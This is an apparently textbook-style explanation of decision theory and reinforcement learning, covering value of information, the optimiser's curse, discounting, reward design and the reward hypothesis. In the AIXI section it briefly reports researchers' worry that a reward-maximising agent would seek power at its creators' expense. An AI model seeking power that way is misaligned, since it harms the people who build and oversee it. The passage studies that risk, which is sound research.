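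The general method, which decision theorists call backward induction, takes an average wherever chance picks the branch and a maximum wherever the agent does. The professor facing the dean's offers also used it. In a game, the opponent picks some of the branches, so the method needs another rule for those.

Working backward also saves a lot of computation, and *Decision Theory*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, gives formulas for how much. If an agent makes four decisions, each between two actions, and sees three yes-or-no facts before each one, those facts have eight combinations. There are therefore 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for each decision and 256⁴, or about 4.3 billion, complete policies. Backward induction evaluates only 4 × 256 = 1,024 rules.

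### What information is worth

Suppose the robot can check a traffic camera before setting off. If the fast road is clear, it takes that road and scores 1. If there are roadworks, it takes the slow road and scores 0.88. Its expected utility with the camera is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.964, compared with 0.928 without it. The difference, 0.036, is the value of information, which is the most utility the robot should give up to see the picture. A late delivery lowers utility by 0.2, so checking is worthwhile if the wait makes fewer than 18 in every 100 deliveries late that would otherwise have been on time.

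If the robot had no side street to turn down, the camera would be worth 0.964 − 0.88 = 0.084, more than twice as much. A warning is worth less to an agent that can recover from a surprise with little loss of utility.

*The Value of Information and Control*, from the same textbook as the example of the robot with pads, lists some general properties of the value of information. It is never negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. It is zero if the agent would do the same thing whatever it learned. A noisy sensor is never worth more than a perfect one. If the camera gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, its value falls from 0.036 to 0.024. At 30% its value is zero, because even after a report of roadworks, the fast road's expected utility is still as high as the slow road's.

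Controlling a variable can be worth less to an agent than observing it. The textbook describes an agent that has to decide whether to report a fire and can check for smoke first. Its best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent could make or prevent smoke itself, without seeing whether there was a fire, the figure would drop to −23.2, because smoke would no longer be evidence of fire.

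### Caution about risk

Many goals involve an amount, such as money or doses of medicine. If a designer uses the amount itself as the utility, the machine will be neutral about risk. It will rank a certain $50 and a 50% chance of $100 equally. *Simple Decisions* points out that anyone who maximised expected money would not buy insurance, since policies cost more on average than they pay out.

A utility function that flattens as the amount grows makes the machine cautious. Take a coin flip that pays $10 or $100, and let utility be the square root of the money. The two prizes score 3.16 and 10, so the flip scores 6.58, the same as a certain $43. The average prize is $55, so this machine would give up almost $12 to avoid the risk. Economists call the $43 the certainty equivalent. A common family of curves has a setting, λ, for the amount of caution:

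```
u(x) = (x^(1−λ) − 1) / (1 − λ)
```

| λ | Attitude | Certain amount worth as much as the coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neutral | $55 |
| 0.5 | Cautious (square root) | $43 |
| 1 (in the limit) | More cautious (logarithm) | $32 |
| 5 | Very cautious | $12 |

A curve that bends upward makes the machine seek out gambles instead. The choice of curve can also have side effects. Quadratic utility, λx − x², is simple to work with but starts to fall once x passes λ/2. Beyond that point, the machine will prefer less money to more unless the designer caps the utility there.

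The parcel robot doesn't need such a curve. Its utility of 0.8 for a late delivery came from choices between gambles, so it already includes the designer's attitude to risk. Taking the square root of 0.8 would count the designer's caution twice.

### The optimiser's curse

The robot's probabilities and utilities are estimates, and choosing the highest of several estimates tends to select one that is too high. Suppose ten routes are equally good, and the error in each route's estimate is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten will be too high by about 1.5 on average. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?* (Vilkkumaa and Liesiö, 2022) gives an average overstatement of 0.56 for two options and 1.74 for fifteen. For a computer that compares a million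 plans, it would be almost 5.

The effect shrinks when one option is much better than the others. In a 2007 correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler give figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring options differ by one standard deviation of the error, the option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.54 on average (corrected from 0.22) and is the best option 73% of the time. If they differ by three standard deviations, the shortfall is 0.07 and the chosen option is the best 98% of the time.

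*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the choice may be sensible and only the forecast too optimistic. In a decision tree, however, an optimistic forecast for a later choice also affects earlier ones. If the robot overrates the better of its two options at the roadworks, it also overrates the fast road, and may wrongly prefer it to a slow road that has no later choices to overrate.

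Choices also suffer when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on the forum post *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins. One is reliably labeled 50. The labels on the other nine can be off by up to 20, and the highest is 60. Each of those nine boxes actually holds 45 coins, so anyone who trusted the highest label would get 45 coins instead of 50.

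Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what is normal for options of that kind, and to pull harder on the less reliable ones. If true values and errors both follow bell curves, the formula is

```
corrected = w × estimate + (1 − w) × usual value,   where w = σ² / (σ² + τ²)
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of the options' true values, and τ is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. Suppose roads usually score about 0.80, with a σ of 0.05. An untried road has an estimate of 0.95 and a τ of 0.10, so w is 0.2 and the corrected score is 0.83. A familiar road has an estimate of 0.90 and a τ of 0.02, so w is 0.86 and the corrected score is 0.89. The robot should take the familiar road. If σ, τ and the usual value are right, the winner's corrected score is neither too high nor too low on average.

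Those numbers are hard to find, and several commenters under the forum post asked where they were supposed to come from. Past records can supply them, but only for the options that somebody chose. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied this problem using data on 5,610 Californian highway projects, where the state usually hired the lowest bidder. The winning bids came to $24.88 billion, and the state paid $2.77 billion more than that. Using the losing bids as well, they estimate that about 24% of the overrun came from bids being too low in general and the rest from picking the lowest. Analysing only the winners can give a badly wrong split. In one of their simulations, general bias caused 44% of the disappointment. A standard regression on the winners estimated its share at 100%, and their method estimated it at 49%.

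In 2007, Gelman and two colleagues studied another remedy, the parametric bootstrap. The analyst repeatedly simulates the whole process of estimating and choosing, measures the average overstatement, and subtracts it. This method also relies on a model of the errors and takes more computing.

### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Maximizing expected utility can also go wrong when every number is correct. Suppose a designer gives a robot one point per parcel, with no upper limit. A one-in-a-billion chance of delivering 10 billion parcels then has an expected utility of 10, so the robot will choose it over a guaranteed five parcels, even though it will almost always deliver nothing. If the possible delivery were a thousand times larger, the robot should accept a chance a thousand times smaller.

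The classic example is the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced in an early form in 1713. Someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that takes one flip, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible result adds $1 to the expected prize, since ½ × 2 = ¼ × 4 = ⅛ × 8 = 1, and the number of flips has no limit. The expected prize is therefore infinite, although the player has a three in four chance of winning $4 or less.

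*The St. Petersburg Paradox*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, covers three centuries of attempts to resolve the paradox. In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramér suggested using the square root of the money as its utility, which makes his version of the game, with prizes half as large, worth about 2.9 coins. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that making utility grow more slowly than money isn't enough. If the prizes grow so fast that their utilities are 2, 4, 8 and so on, the expected utility is infinite again.

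A more thorough remedy is to put a ceiling on utility. With a ceiling of 100 points, a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize is worth at most a ten-millionth of a point, and the robot takes the five parcels. The continuity axiom also supports a ceiling, since no ordinary gamble can be exactly as good as something of infinite value. The drawback is that the machine ignores differences above the ceiling. If utility reaches 100 points at a hundred parcels, the machine will treat a thousand parcels and a million as equally good, so the designer has to decide in advance when more parcels should stop adding utility.

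The naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777 that people should ignore very small probabilities. He noticed that a healthy man of 56 doesn't worry about dying in the next 24 hours, which had a chance of about 1 in 10,000, and took that as his threshold. But small risks add up. A robot following this rule would ignore a 1 in 20,000 chance of injuring somebody on each trip, and over 100,000 trips it would injure five people on average. The rule also depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Each order of a shuffled pack of cards has a chance of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, so a strict version would ignore all of them. The philosopher Nicholas Smith lets the threshold vary between decisions, which avoids some of these problems, but somebody must then set it for each decision.

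Lara Buchak's risk-weighted formula, which accommodated Allais's choices, also lowers the value of the long shot. If the weighting squares the probability, the one-in-a-billion chance of 10 billion parcels is worth only 0.00000001 parcels. But the formula still gives infinite value to a St Petersburg game whose prizes quadruple each time instead of doubling, and Buchak accepts that the agent must also ignore some small probabilities.

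Some writers reply that nobody could ever pay the larger prizes, but this doesn't help a machine that isn't sure they're right. Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson point out that if an agent gives any chance at all to the game being genuine, every option that might lead to playing it has infinite expected utility, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between them. A ceiling on utility seems the safest choice for a designer, because it works even when the machine's probabilities for strange events are badly wrong.

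### Too many outcomes to list

The procedure starts by listing every outcome, which is rarely possible. If a robot passes ten junctions, has three choices at each, and can meet any of four traffic conditions after each choice, there are 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, possible trips. Designers can reduce this number by describing the world with separate variables and dropping those that don't affect the utility, or by looking only a few steps ahead and using an estimate for the rest.

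A third way is to simulate a random sample of trips and average their utilities. The two original roads have scores of 0.86 and 0.88. After 100 simulated trips on each, the robot would pick the wrong road about one time in four, because chance differences between the samples can easily exceed the gap of 0.02. With 1,000 trips on each, it would be wrong about 2% of the time. Each mistake lowers expected utility by only 0.02, so the extra simulations may not be worth the delay. Sampling also makes the estimates noisy, so the optimiser's curse applies again.

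### AIXI and unlimited computation

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described AIXI, an ideal agent for which computation is no obstacle. AIXI starts without knowing how its surroundings work. It considers every computer program that could be producing its observations and gives shorter programs more weight, halving the weight for each extra bit of length. It drops the programs that conflict with what it has seen, then works backward through all possible futures and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly, even with unlimited time, but researchers have built rough approximations that play simple games.

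AIXI originally maximised external rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (December 2025), Wyeth and Hutter extended it to utility functions that score the agent's whole history of actions and observations. They did this partly because they worried that a reward maximiser would seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever rewards the creators chose. A user-specified utility function might avoid this, but they don't show which one would.

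Wyeth and Hutter also show that some utility functions leave the agent with no best policy. For example, suppose the agent has a button, and its utility is 1 − 1/t if it first presses the button at step t and 0 if it never does. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9 and pressing at step 100 gives 0.99, so it is always better to wait one more step, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which means that a long enough initial stretch of history determines the utility to any desired precision.

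A harder problem is that some of the programs AIXI considers stop making predictions partway through. Researchers have often interpreted this as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next and assuming the worst continuation, much like the cautious rule for Ellsberg's urn. The two interpretations can lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at every step, while a risky one gives 2 but has a 50% chance each time of ending the predictions before the reward arrives. Rewards are weighted by 1/2 at the first step, 1/4 at the second, and so on. Always choosing the safe action has a value of 1. Always choosing the risky one has a value of 2/3 if the end of predictions means death, but 4/3 if it means ignorance and the lowest reward the agent could still receive is 1 per step.

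## Writing the goal as rewards added up over time

A utility function scores a finished outcome, such as a delivered parcel. This is awkward for a robot that makes deliveries for years, because its work may never finish. Gao (2021), in the University of Waterloo lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, handles this by giving a reward at each step and combining the rewards as they come in.

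The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which has four parts:

- a set of states
- the actions available in each state
- the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), meaning the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′
- the rewards R(s, a, s′) for each such step

"Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend only on the current step, not on how the agent got there. If a hot motor is more likely to fail, for example, the state has to include the motor's temperature.

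Most definitions add a discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1. The return is then

```
G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …
```

With γ = 0.9, the rewards 0, 0 and 1 give a return of 0.81.

### A special kind of utility

A utility function over whole histories can assign any number to each history. The return is much more restricted because it is a sum of the rewards from each step, with each reward weighted only by when it comes.

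Some goals can't be written as a discounted sum of rewards. An exercise in *Making Complex Decisions*, another chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook, gives an example in which the utility of a sequence is the highest reward anywhere in it. Suppose a robot's day is as good as its best delivery, and two days both begin with a delivery worth 5. One continues with a delivery worth 3 and the other with one worth 4. The days tie at 5, although the second would be better without the shared first delivery. With a discounted sum, removing a shared first step never changes which history is better, so the agent can ignore the rewards it has already collected when it decides what to do next.

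### The Bellman equation

Every term of the return after the first contains γ, so we can take it outside a bracket:

```
G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …
  = r₁ + γ(r₂ + γr₃ + γ²r₄ + …)
```

The bracket is the return from the second step. The return is therefore the next reward plus γ times the return after that. Averaging over the possible next states, and assuming that the agent always takes the best action, gives the Bellman equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

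```
V(s) = the largest, over actions a, of  Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]
```

V(s) is the value of state s under the best policy, and the sum covers every possible next state. Backward induction uses the same averages and maximums but starts from the end, and here there may be no end. A state can also lead back to itself, so its value can appear on both sides of the equation.

Value iteration avoids this problem by starting with a guess of 0 for the value of every state. It puts those guesses into the right-hand side and uses the results as the next guesses. One pass through all the states is called a sweep.

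Suppose a robot at the depot can leave a parcel in a locker, which earns 0.5 and ends the job, or drive onto the road toward the customer. At each step on the road, it has an 80% chance of reaching the customer's door and a 20% chance of staying there in traffic. Handing over the parcel at the door earns 1 and ends the job. All other rewards are 0, the finished state has a value of 0, and γ is 0.9.

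| Sweep | Depot | Road | Door | Best choice at the depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 1 | Locker |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.720 | 1 | Locker |
| 3 | 0.648 | 0.850 | 1 | Drive |
| 4 | 0.765 | 0.873 | 1 | Drive |
| 5 | 0.786 | 0.877 | 1 | Drive |
| 6 | 0.789 | 0.878 | 1 | Drive |
| Exact value | 0.790 | 0.878 | 1 | Drive |

In the second sweep, the road is worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.72. The depot's calculation still uses the road's old value of 0, so the locker looks better. In the third sweep, driving is worth 0.9 × 0.72 = 0.648, which is more than the locker is worth. The reward at the door affects states one step further back with each sweep.

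Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, explain why this works from any starting guesses. When γ is below 1, each sweep multiplies the largest error by γ or less. Reducing the error to 1% of its original size therefore takes at most about 44 sweeps at γ = 0.9, but can take 460 at 0.99 and 4,600 at 0.999.

*MDP*, a worked example in code by Hahsler, gives the standard rule for when to stop sweeping. Once the largest change in a sweep is below ε(1 − γ)/γ, every value is within ε of its true value. For an accuracy of 0.01 at γ = 0.9, the threshold is 0.0011, and the largest change in the parcel example falls below it on the seventh sweep. Hahsler's program uses γ = 1 on a small grid, which makes the threshold 0, so it sweeps until the values stop changing, which took 58 sweeps.

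Value iteration requires the transition probabilities. Reinforcement learning solves the same equation without them, by estimating values from the steps an agent actually takes (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

### The discount factor changes the goal

With the same rewards, the robot in the example would use the locker if γ were below about 0.73. The designer's choice of γ is therefore part of the goal.

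Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 1 after 10 steps and a reward of 2 after 30. At γ = 0.9, the first is worth 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35 and the second is worth 2 × 0.9³⁰ = 0.08, so the agent takes the first. At γ = 0.99, they are worth 0.90 and 1.48, so it takes the second. The two are worth the same when γ¹⁰ = 2γ³⁰, which gives γ²⁰ = ½, so γ is about 0.966.

A general rule for such choices, given in *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, −ln γ. A reward that doubles over 20 steps grows at a rate of ln 2 / 20, or about 3.5% per step. The discount rate is 10.5% per step at γ = 0.9 and 1.0% at γ = 0.99, so only the agent with γ = 0.99 should wait.

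Small differences in γ have large effects over long delays:

| γ | Weight after 10 steps | After 30 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 0.042 | 0.000027 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶ |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.000043 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away is worth 0.000043 now, so an agent would give it up to avoid an immediate penalty of 0.0001.

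The right γ also depends on how long a step lasts. If an engineer makes a robot decide ten times as often, γ has to rise from 0.99 to about 0.999 to keep the robot's preferences the same. If γ stayed at 0.99, the robot would discount future rewards ten times as fast in real time.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

A designer may prefer early rewards because, for example, money earns interest or something could stop the agent before it collects the later ones. Gao reads a γ of 0.9 as a 10% chance at each step that the next state never comes. The agent then has a 90% chance of reaching the second reward and an 81% chance of reaching the third, so the expected undiscounted sum is r₁ + 0.9r₂ + 0.81r₃ + …, which equals the discounted return. On this reading, an agent with a γ of 0.9 runs for 10 steps on average, and one with a γ of 0.99 runs for 100.

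Dewanto and Gallagher note that reading γ as the chance of continuing assumes the same chance of stopping in every state, whatever the agent does. That assumption would suit a power cut, but not a breakdown that is more likely on kerbs. If a designer uses a single γ for both, the robot has no reason to avoid kerbs. It is better to include breakdowns in the transition probabilities.

The designer must also know the chance of stopping. Suppose the designer thinks the chance of continuing at each step is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.99. The robot then has a 63% chance of lasting 10 steps, as if γ were 0.954, and an 18% chance of lasting 100, as if γ were 0.983, so no single γ fits both. Tannira and Bettencourt show that this kind of uncertainty makes the discount rate fall with delay, a pattern psychologists often find in people.

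Often neither reason applies. A programmer may set γ to 0.99 for a warehouse robot because the calculations converge faster, even though nobody expects the robot to stop after 100 steps. Tannira and Bettencourt observe that reinforcement learning researchers mostly treat γ this way.

### Total, discounted and average reward

The alternatives to discounting are to add the rewards without weights or to take their average per step.

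| Score | Formula | Where it fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | Tasks that are sure to end, such as games | Can be infinite if the task never ends |
| Discounted | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | Tasks where delay matters or an outside event may stop the agent | Distant rewards count for almost nothing |
| Average | (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n, as n grows without limit | Tasks that never end, such as cooling a data centre | Ignores anything that happens only a limited number of times |

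If the agent can repeat the choice between 1 after 10 steps and 2 after 30, the smaller reward becomes the better choice. In 30 steps the agent could collect it three times, for a total of 3 instead of 2. The average is 0.1 per step for the smaller reward and 0.067 for the larger. Discounting gives the same ranking in this case. At γ = 0.99, an endless series of the smaller rewards is worth 9.5, and an endless series of the larger ones is worth 5.7.

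If the larger reward is raised to 4, its average becomes 0.133 per step, making it the better long-run choice, but an agent with a γ below about 0.974 still chooses the small rewards. *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) has a similar example with a threshold of about 0.80. It also cites a proof that for any γ below 1, there are problems where discounting leads to the wrong policy.

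For any one problem with finitely many states and actions, however, David Blackwell showed in 1962 that there is a threshold below 1 such that the same policy is optimal for every γ between the threshold and 1. That policy also has the highest average reward. As γ approaches 1, the discounted return times (1 − γ) approaches the average reward. *A Computationally Efficient Algorithm for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs* (2025) uses this limit to solve average-reward problems with discounted methods.

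Dewanto and Gallagher say the threshold for γ is hard to work out even when the designer knows all the probabilities and rewards. They estimated it at about 0.83 for one small navigation task. Setting γ much higher than necessary slows learning. They also cite a result that when rewards are rare, a γ below the threshold can improve the learned policy, because the benefit of making values easier to estimate can outweigh the harm of pursuing a slightly wrong goal.

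*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) makes a stronger objection to discounting in tasks that never end. The best policy is usually defined as the one with the highest value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for each state, but a neural network of limited size may be unable to represent it. Among the policies the network can represent, one may do better in some states and another in others, so choosing the best one requires deciding how much each state counts. Counting only the starting states would be odd, because the agent may never see them again. Weighting each state by how often the agent visits it ranks policies by their average reward, whatever the value of γ, so the paper recommends using the average reward directly.

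This argument is good for data centres and warehouses but weak for games, where the total reward from the start is a natural score. Average reward can also suit tasks that end, if the agent does them repeatedly. Dewanto and Gallagher link the end of each episode to the start of the next. A delivery robot's score then becomes parcels delivered per step. A slow delivery lowers that score because the robot could have used the time for other deliveries, so no one has to choose a separate penalty for time.

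### Rewards for a task that ends

The simplest reward for a single task is 1 for success at the end and 0 for everything else. With γ = 1, the expected return is the probability of success. This objective is clear, but it gives the same return for succeeding in 10 steps as for succeeding in 10,000.

A small penalty per step encourages the agent to finish sooner. The size of the penalty sets how much saving time counts relative to succeeding. If success earns a reward of 1 and the penalty is 0.001 per step, saving 100 steps is worth as much as raising the chance of success by 10 percentage points. A designer who thinks this overvalues speed should lower the penalty.

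Discounting has a similar effect. If a policy succeeds with probability p and takes L steps when it does, its expected return is about p × (1 − (1 − γ)(L − 1)) when γ is close to 1, so each step of a successful run lowers that run's return by roughly 1 − γ. Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time in 200 steps and another succeeds 85% of the time in 100. The first has the higher return at γ = 0.9999 (0.88 against 0.84), but the second does at γ = 0.999 (0.77 against 0.74). Unlike a per-step penalty, discounting doesn't penalise long failures, since a reward of 0 is still 0 after any delay.

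Developers have tried discounting on language models, where a step is usually one token (a word or part of a word). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that γ = 1 is standard there, so a correct answer earns the same reward at any length. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025) instead discounted the reward for a correct answer for each reasoning token before it. They picked the γ that shortened answers most without lowering accuracy in training. On a set of school mathematics problems, one model's average answer shrank from 218 tokens to 170 and another's from 125 to 109, with almost no change in accuracy. In a separate test, lower values of γ shortened answers further but could make them less accurate.

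The savings may not carry over to longer tasks. *ProCredit* (2026) describes discounting as a "length tax" on agents that work over many turns, because even a harmless extra turn multiplies all later rewards by γ. In its experiments, discounting made agents use fewer turns at every level of difficulty, and accuracy fell mostly on the medium and hard tasks. Hard tasks may need the extra turns, unlike the padding that a model can sometimes drop from a mathematics answer.

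### When failing early scores best

A step penalty can also make giving up the better choice. Suppose success earns a reward of 1, and a robot has a 30% chance of success if it works for another 400 steps, with a penalty of 0.001 per step. Carrying on is worth 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, while stopping is worth 0, so the robot stops.

If failure instead carries a penalty of −1, carrying on is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) − 0.4 = −0.8, which is better than the −1 for stopping. If every episode ends in either success or failure, the penalty has the same effect on the agent's choices as halving the step cost, because it doubles the gap between the rewards for success and failure. If an episode can also end by running out of time, the penalty should apply then too, or the agent may stall to avoid it. Discounting adds another reason to stall, since at γ = 0.9 a penalty of −1 delayed by 10 steps is worth only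 −0.35.

Gao's notes use a small grid, a standard example from Russell and Norvig's textbook, to show the effect of penalizing each step. The robot starts in the top left corner, and the episode ends when it enters either exit.

```
start    .      .      .
  .     wall    .     −1
  .      .      .     +1
```

Each move goes the intended way 80% of the time and slips to each side 10% of the time. A robot that hits a wall stays where it is. The table gives the best moves from three squares when future rewards are not discounted.

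| Reward per step | From the start | From the third square of the top row | From the square to the left of the −1 exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Right, towards the −1 exit | Right, towards the −1 exit | Down |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Down, towards +1 | Down, the short way to +1 | Down |
| −0.04 | Down, towards +1 | Left, the long way to +1 | Down |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Down, towards +1 | Left, the long way to +1 | Left, into the wall |
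| Above 0 | Any direction | Any direction | Left, into the wall |

The Bellman equation shows why the robot takes the long way round when the reward per step is −0.04. From the third square of the top row, going left leads to states with an average value of 0.651, compared with 0.632 for going down. The downward route is shorter, but it passes the −1 exit, and the robot might slip into it. When the penalty per step is close to zero, the robot avoids this risk even in the square beside the exit. It pushes against the wall until it slips up or down, since neither slip can take it into the exit.

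In the top row of the table, the best policy from the start is to head for the −1 exit, which is four moves away, instead of the +1 exit, which is five. If moves never slipped, the robot would choose the −1 exit once the penalty per step exceeded 2, because saving one step would then be worth more than the difference between the exits. With slips, any penalty above 1.6284 is enough. Such a penalty looks absurdly large because the grid is small. In a task where success takes 1,000 steps longer than failure, a penalty of just over 0.002 per step would have the same effect.

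When every step earns a positive reward, the robot never leaves. Adding the same positive number to every step's reward favours longer episodes, because they have more steps. Rewards differ in this way from utilities, where adding the same number to every outcome doesn't change the agent's choices. Shifting the rewards is harmless only if the agent can't affect how long the episode lasts.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for learning programs, includes two tasks that isolate the problem. The agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. It should keep moving if each step gives a reward of +1 and end the episode if each step gives −1. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a similar result for a version of AIXI that knows how its surroundings work. If ending counts as a reward of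 0 from then on, ending is the worst possible outcome when rewards run from 0 to 1 and the best when they run from −1 to 0.

The same thing happens in practice. In *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), agents learned their rewards from demonstrations of a task. When the learned rewards were always positive, the agents kept each episode going until time ran out in every environment and never learned the task. Always-negative rewards worked well when finishing the task was the only way to end an episode. In environments where episodes could also end in other ways, agents with always-negative rewards finished sooner but succeeded less often than agents whose rewards could be positive or negative.

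## Checking whether summed rewards can express the goal

If a robot's day is judged only by its best delivery, no discounted sum of rewards can express its goal. A designer needs to know how common such goals are, because training can only push a learner towards what the rewards express. In 2004 Rich Sutton proposed an optimistic answer, the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number, the reward. The computer scientist John McCarthy had described intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* points out that if both men are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

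### What would make the hypothesis true

Sutton's sentence is too loose to prove or refute, so *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* first defines each part. A history is everything the agent has observed and done so far. A goal is a ranking of lotteries over histories. One policy is better than another if it produces the better lottery at every history length past some point. The hypothesis is true if every goal has single-step rewards and discounts that rank all policies as the goal does.

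If the reward may depend on the whole history, the four utility axioms are enough. They guarantee a utility for each history, and the reward for a step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility. But computing this reward requires remembering the whole history. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current step, needs a fifth axiom.

### The fifth axiom

The axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires that putting the same step t in front of two different histories multiplies the difference in their utilities by a factor γ(t) from 0 to 1. This factor can depend on the step, but not on what comes afterwards.

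Suppose that delivering a parcel is worth 1 and leaving it in a locker is worth 0.5. A step of waiting earns nothing and has a factor of 0.9. After a wait, the two outcomes are worth 0.9 and 0.45, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.5 to 0.45. An axiom about preferences can't refer to these numbers, so it compares two lotteries instead:

| | 53% chance | 47% chance |
|---|---|---|
| First lottery | Wait, then deliver | Locker now |
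| Second lottery | Wait, then locker | Deliver now |

Both options have an expected utility of 0.71, so the designer should be indifferent between them. In general, the two chances are 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ). If γ were 1, the chances would be equal, and the designer wouldn't care which of the two outcomes the wait delayed.

The main theorem is that a ranking obeys all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function u, a Markov reward r and a step-dependent discount γ for which

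```
u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)
```

Here t·h is the history that starts with step t and continues with h. The utility of a history is therefore the reward for its first step plus the discounted utility of the rest, so it has the same form as the return.

The recursion follows from the axiom if the empty history has utility 0 and r(t) is the utility of step t alone. Applying the axiom to h and the empty history gives u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h), which simplifies to u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Reversing the algebra shows that any utility of this form obeys the axiom.

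In this theorem, the preferences determine the discount factor, which designers normally pick themselves. A factor of 1 at every step gives total or average reward, and a constant factor below 1 gives ordinary discounting. A factor of 0 makes everything after that step irrelevant, as at the end of an episode. The preferences also determine the reward, except for its scale. Adding a constant to every reward can change the goal, as it did for the grid robot that never left.

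In 2022, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh proposed a simpler rule, which is a convenient first test of a goal, that a shared first step never changes which of two lotteries is better. The axiom would be equivalent to this rule if γ(t) could be any positive number. The best-delivery robot fails the full axiom because no single factor works for a first delivery worth 5. That delivery removes the difference between later deliveries worth 3 and 4, which requires a factor of 0, but preserves the difference between 6 and 7, which requires a factor of 1.

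### Two doors of different colours

Suppose a robot paints two doors, one after the other, each either red or blue. The designer wants the doors to be different colours. The state records only which door comes next, so the reward for painting the second door can't depend on the colour of the first.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied three ways of stating a task:

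- a set of acceptable policies, such as the two that paint the doors different colours
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of histories of a fixed length, such as "safely reach the goal within 30 steps, or at least the halfway point within 20"

For each kind, they proved that some tasks have no Markov reward that expresses them in some environments. Their main example has the same structure as the door example. An agent alternates between two states, has the same two actions in each, and should choose different actions in the two states.

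Write V₁₂ for the value of taking action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The actions don't affect which state comes next, so each value is the sum of a part x from the first state and a part y from the second. It follows that

```
V₁₂ + V₂₁ = (x₁ + y₂) + (x₂ + y₁)
          = (x₁ + y₁) + (x₂ + y₂) = V₁₁ + V₂₂
```

If both good policies were better than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward can make both bad policies worse than both good ones. The preference breaks the fifth axiom because the better second colour depends on the first door: it is blue after a red door and red after a blue one.

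A small change to the goal can make it expressible. Suppose the designer wants at least one red door. If each red door earns a reward of 1, two red doors score 2, one scores 1 and none scores 0, so every acceptable policy beats the unacceptable one. But this reward also favours two red doors over one. If the designer requires all three acceptable policies to tie, the reward can't depend on either door's colour, so two blue doors get the same score too.

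Summed rewards also cannot express the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is the robot's position. Four policies are acceptable: always left, always right, always up and always down. The reward for a move can depend on the robot's square but not on its previous move, so it cannot depend on whether the robot has changed direction.

Abel and colleagues also give a less troubling example, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can make one better than the other, but they lead to identical histories, so a designer who cares about what happens has no reason to prefer either.

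### Letting a program look for the reward

For a small environment, a computer can check whether summed rewards can express the goal. A policy's value is a sum of the rewards for each state and action, each weighted by the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. The designer's requirements are therefore linear in the unknown rewards. Abel and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints, to search for rewards that meet them.

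For a set of acceptable policies, the program requires all of them to have equal values and certain unacceptable ones to have values at least ε lower. It then maximizes ε. If the maximum is above 0, the program has found a suitable reward; otherwise, none exists.

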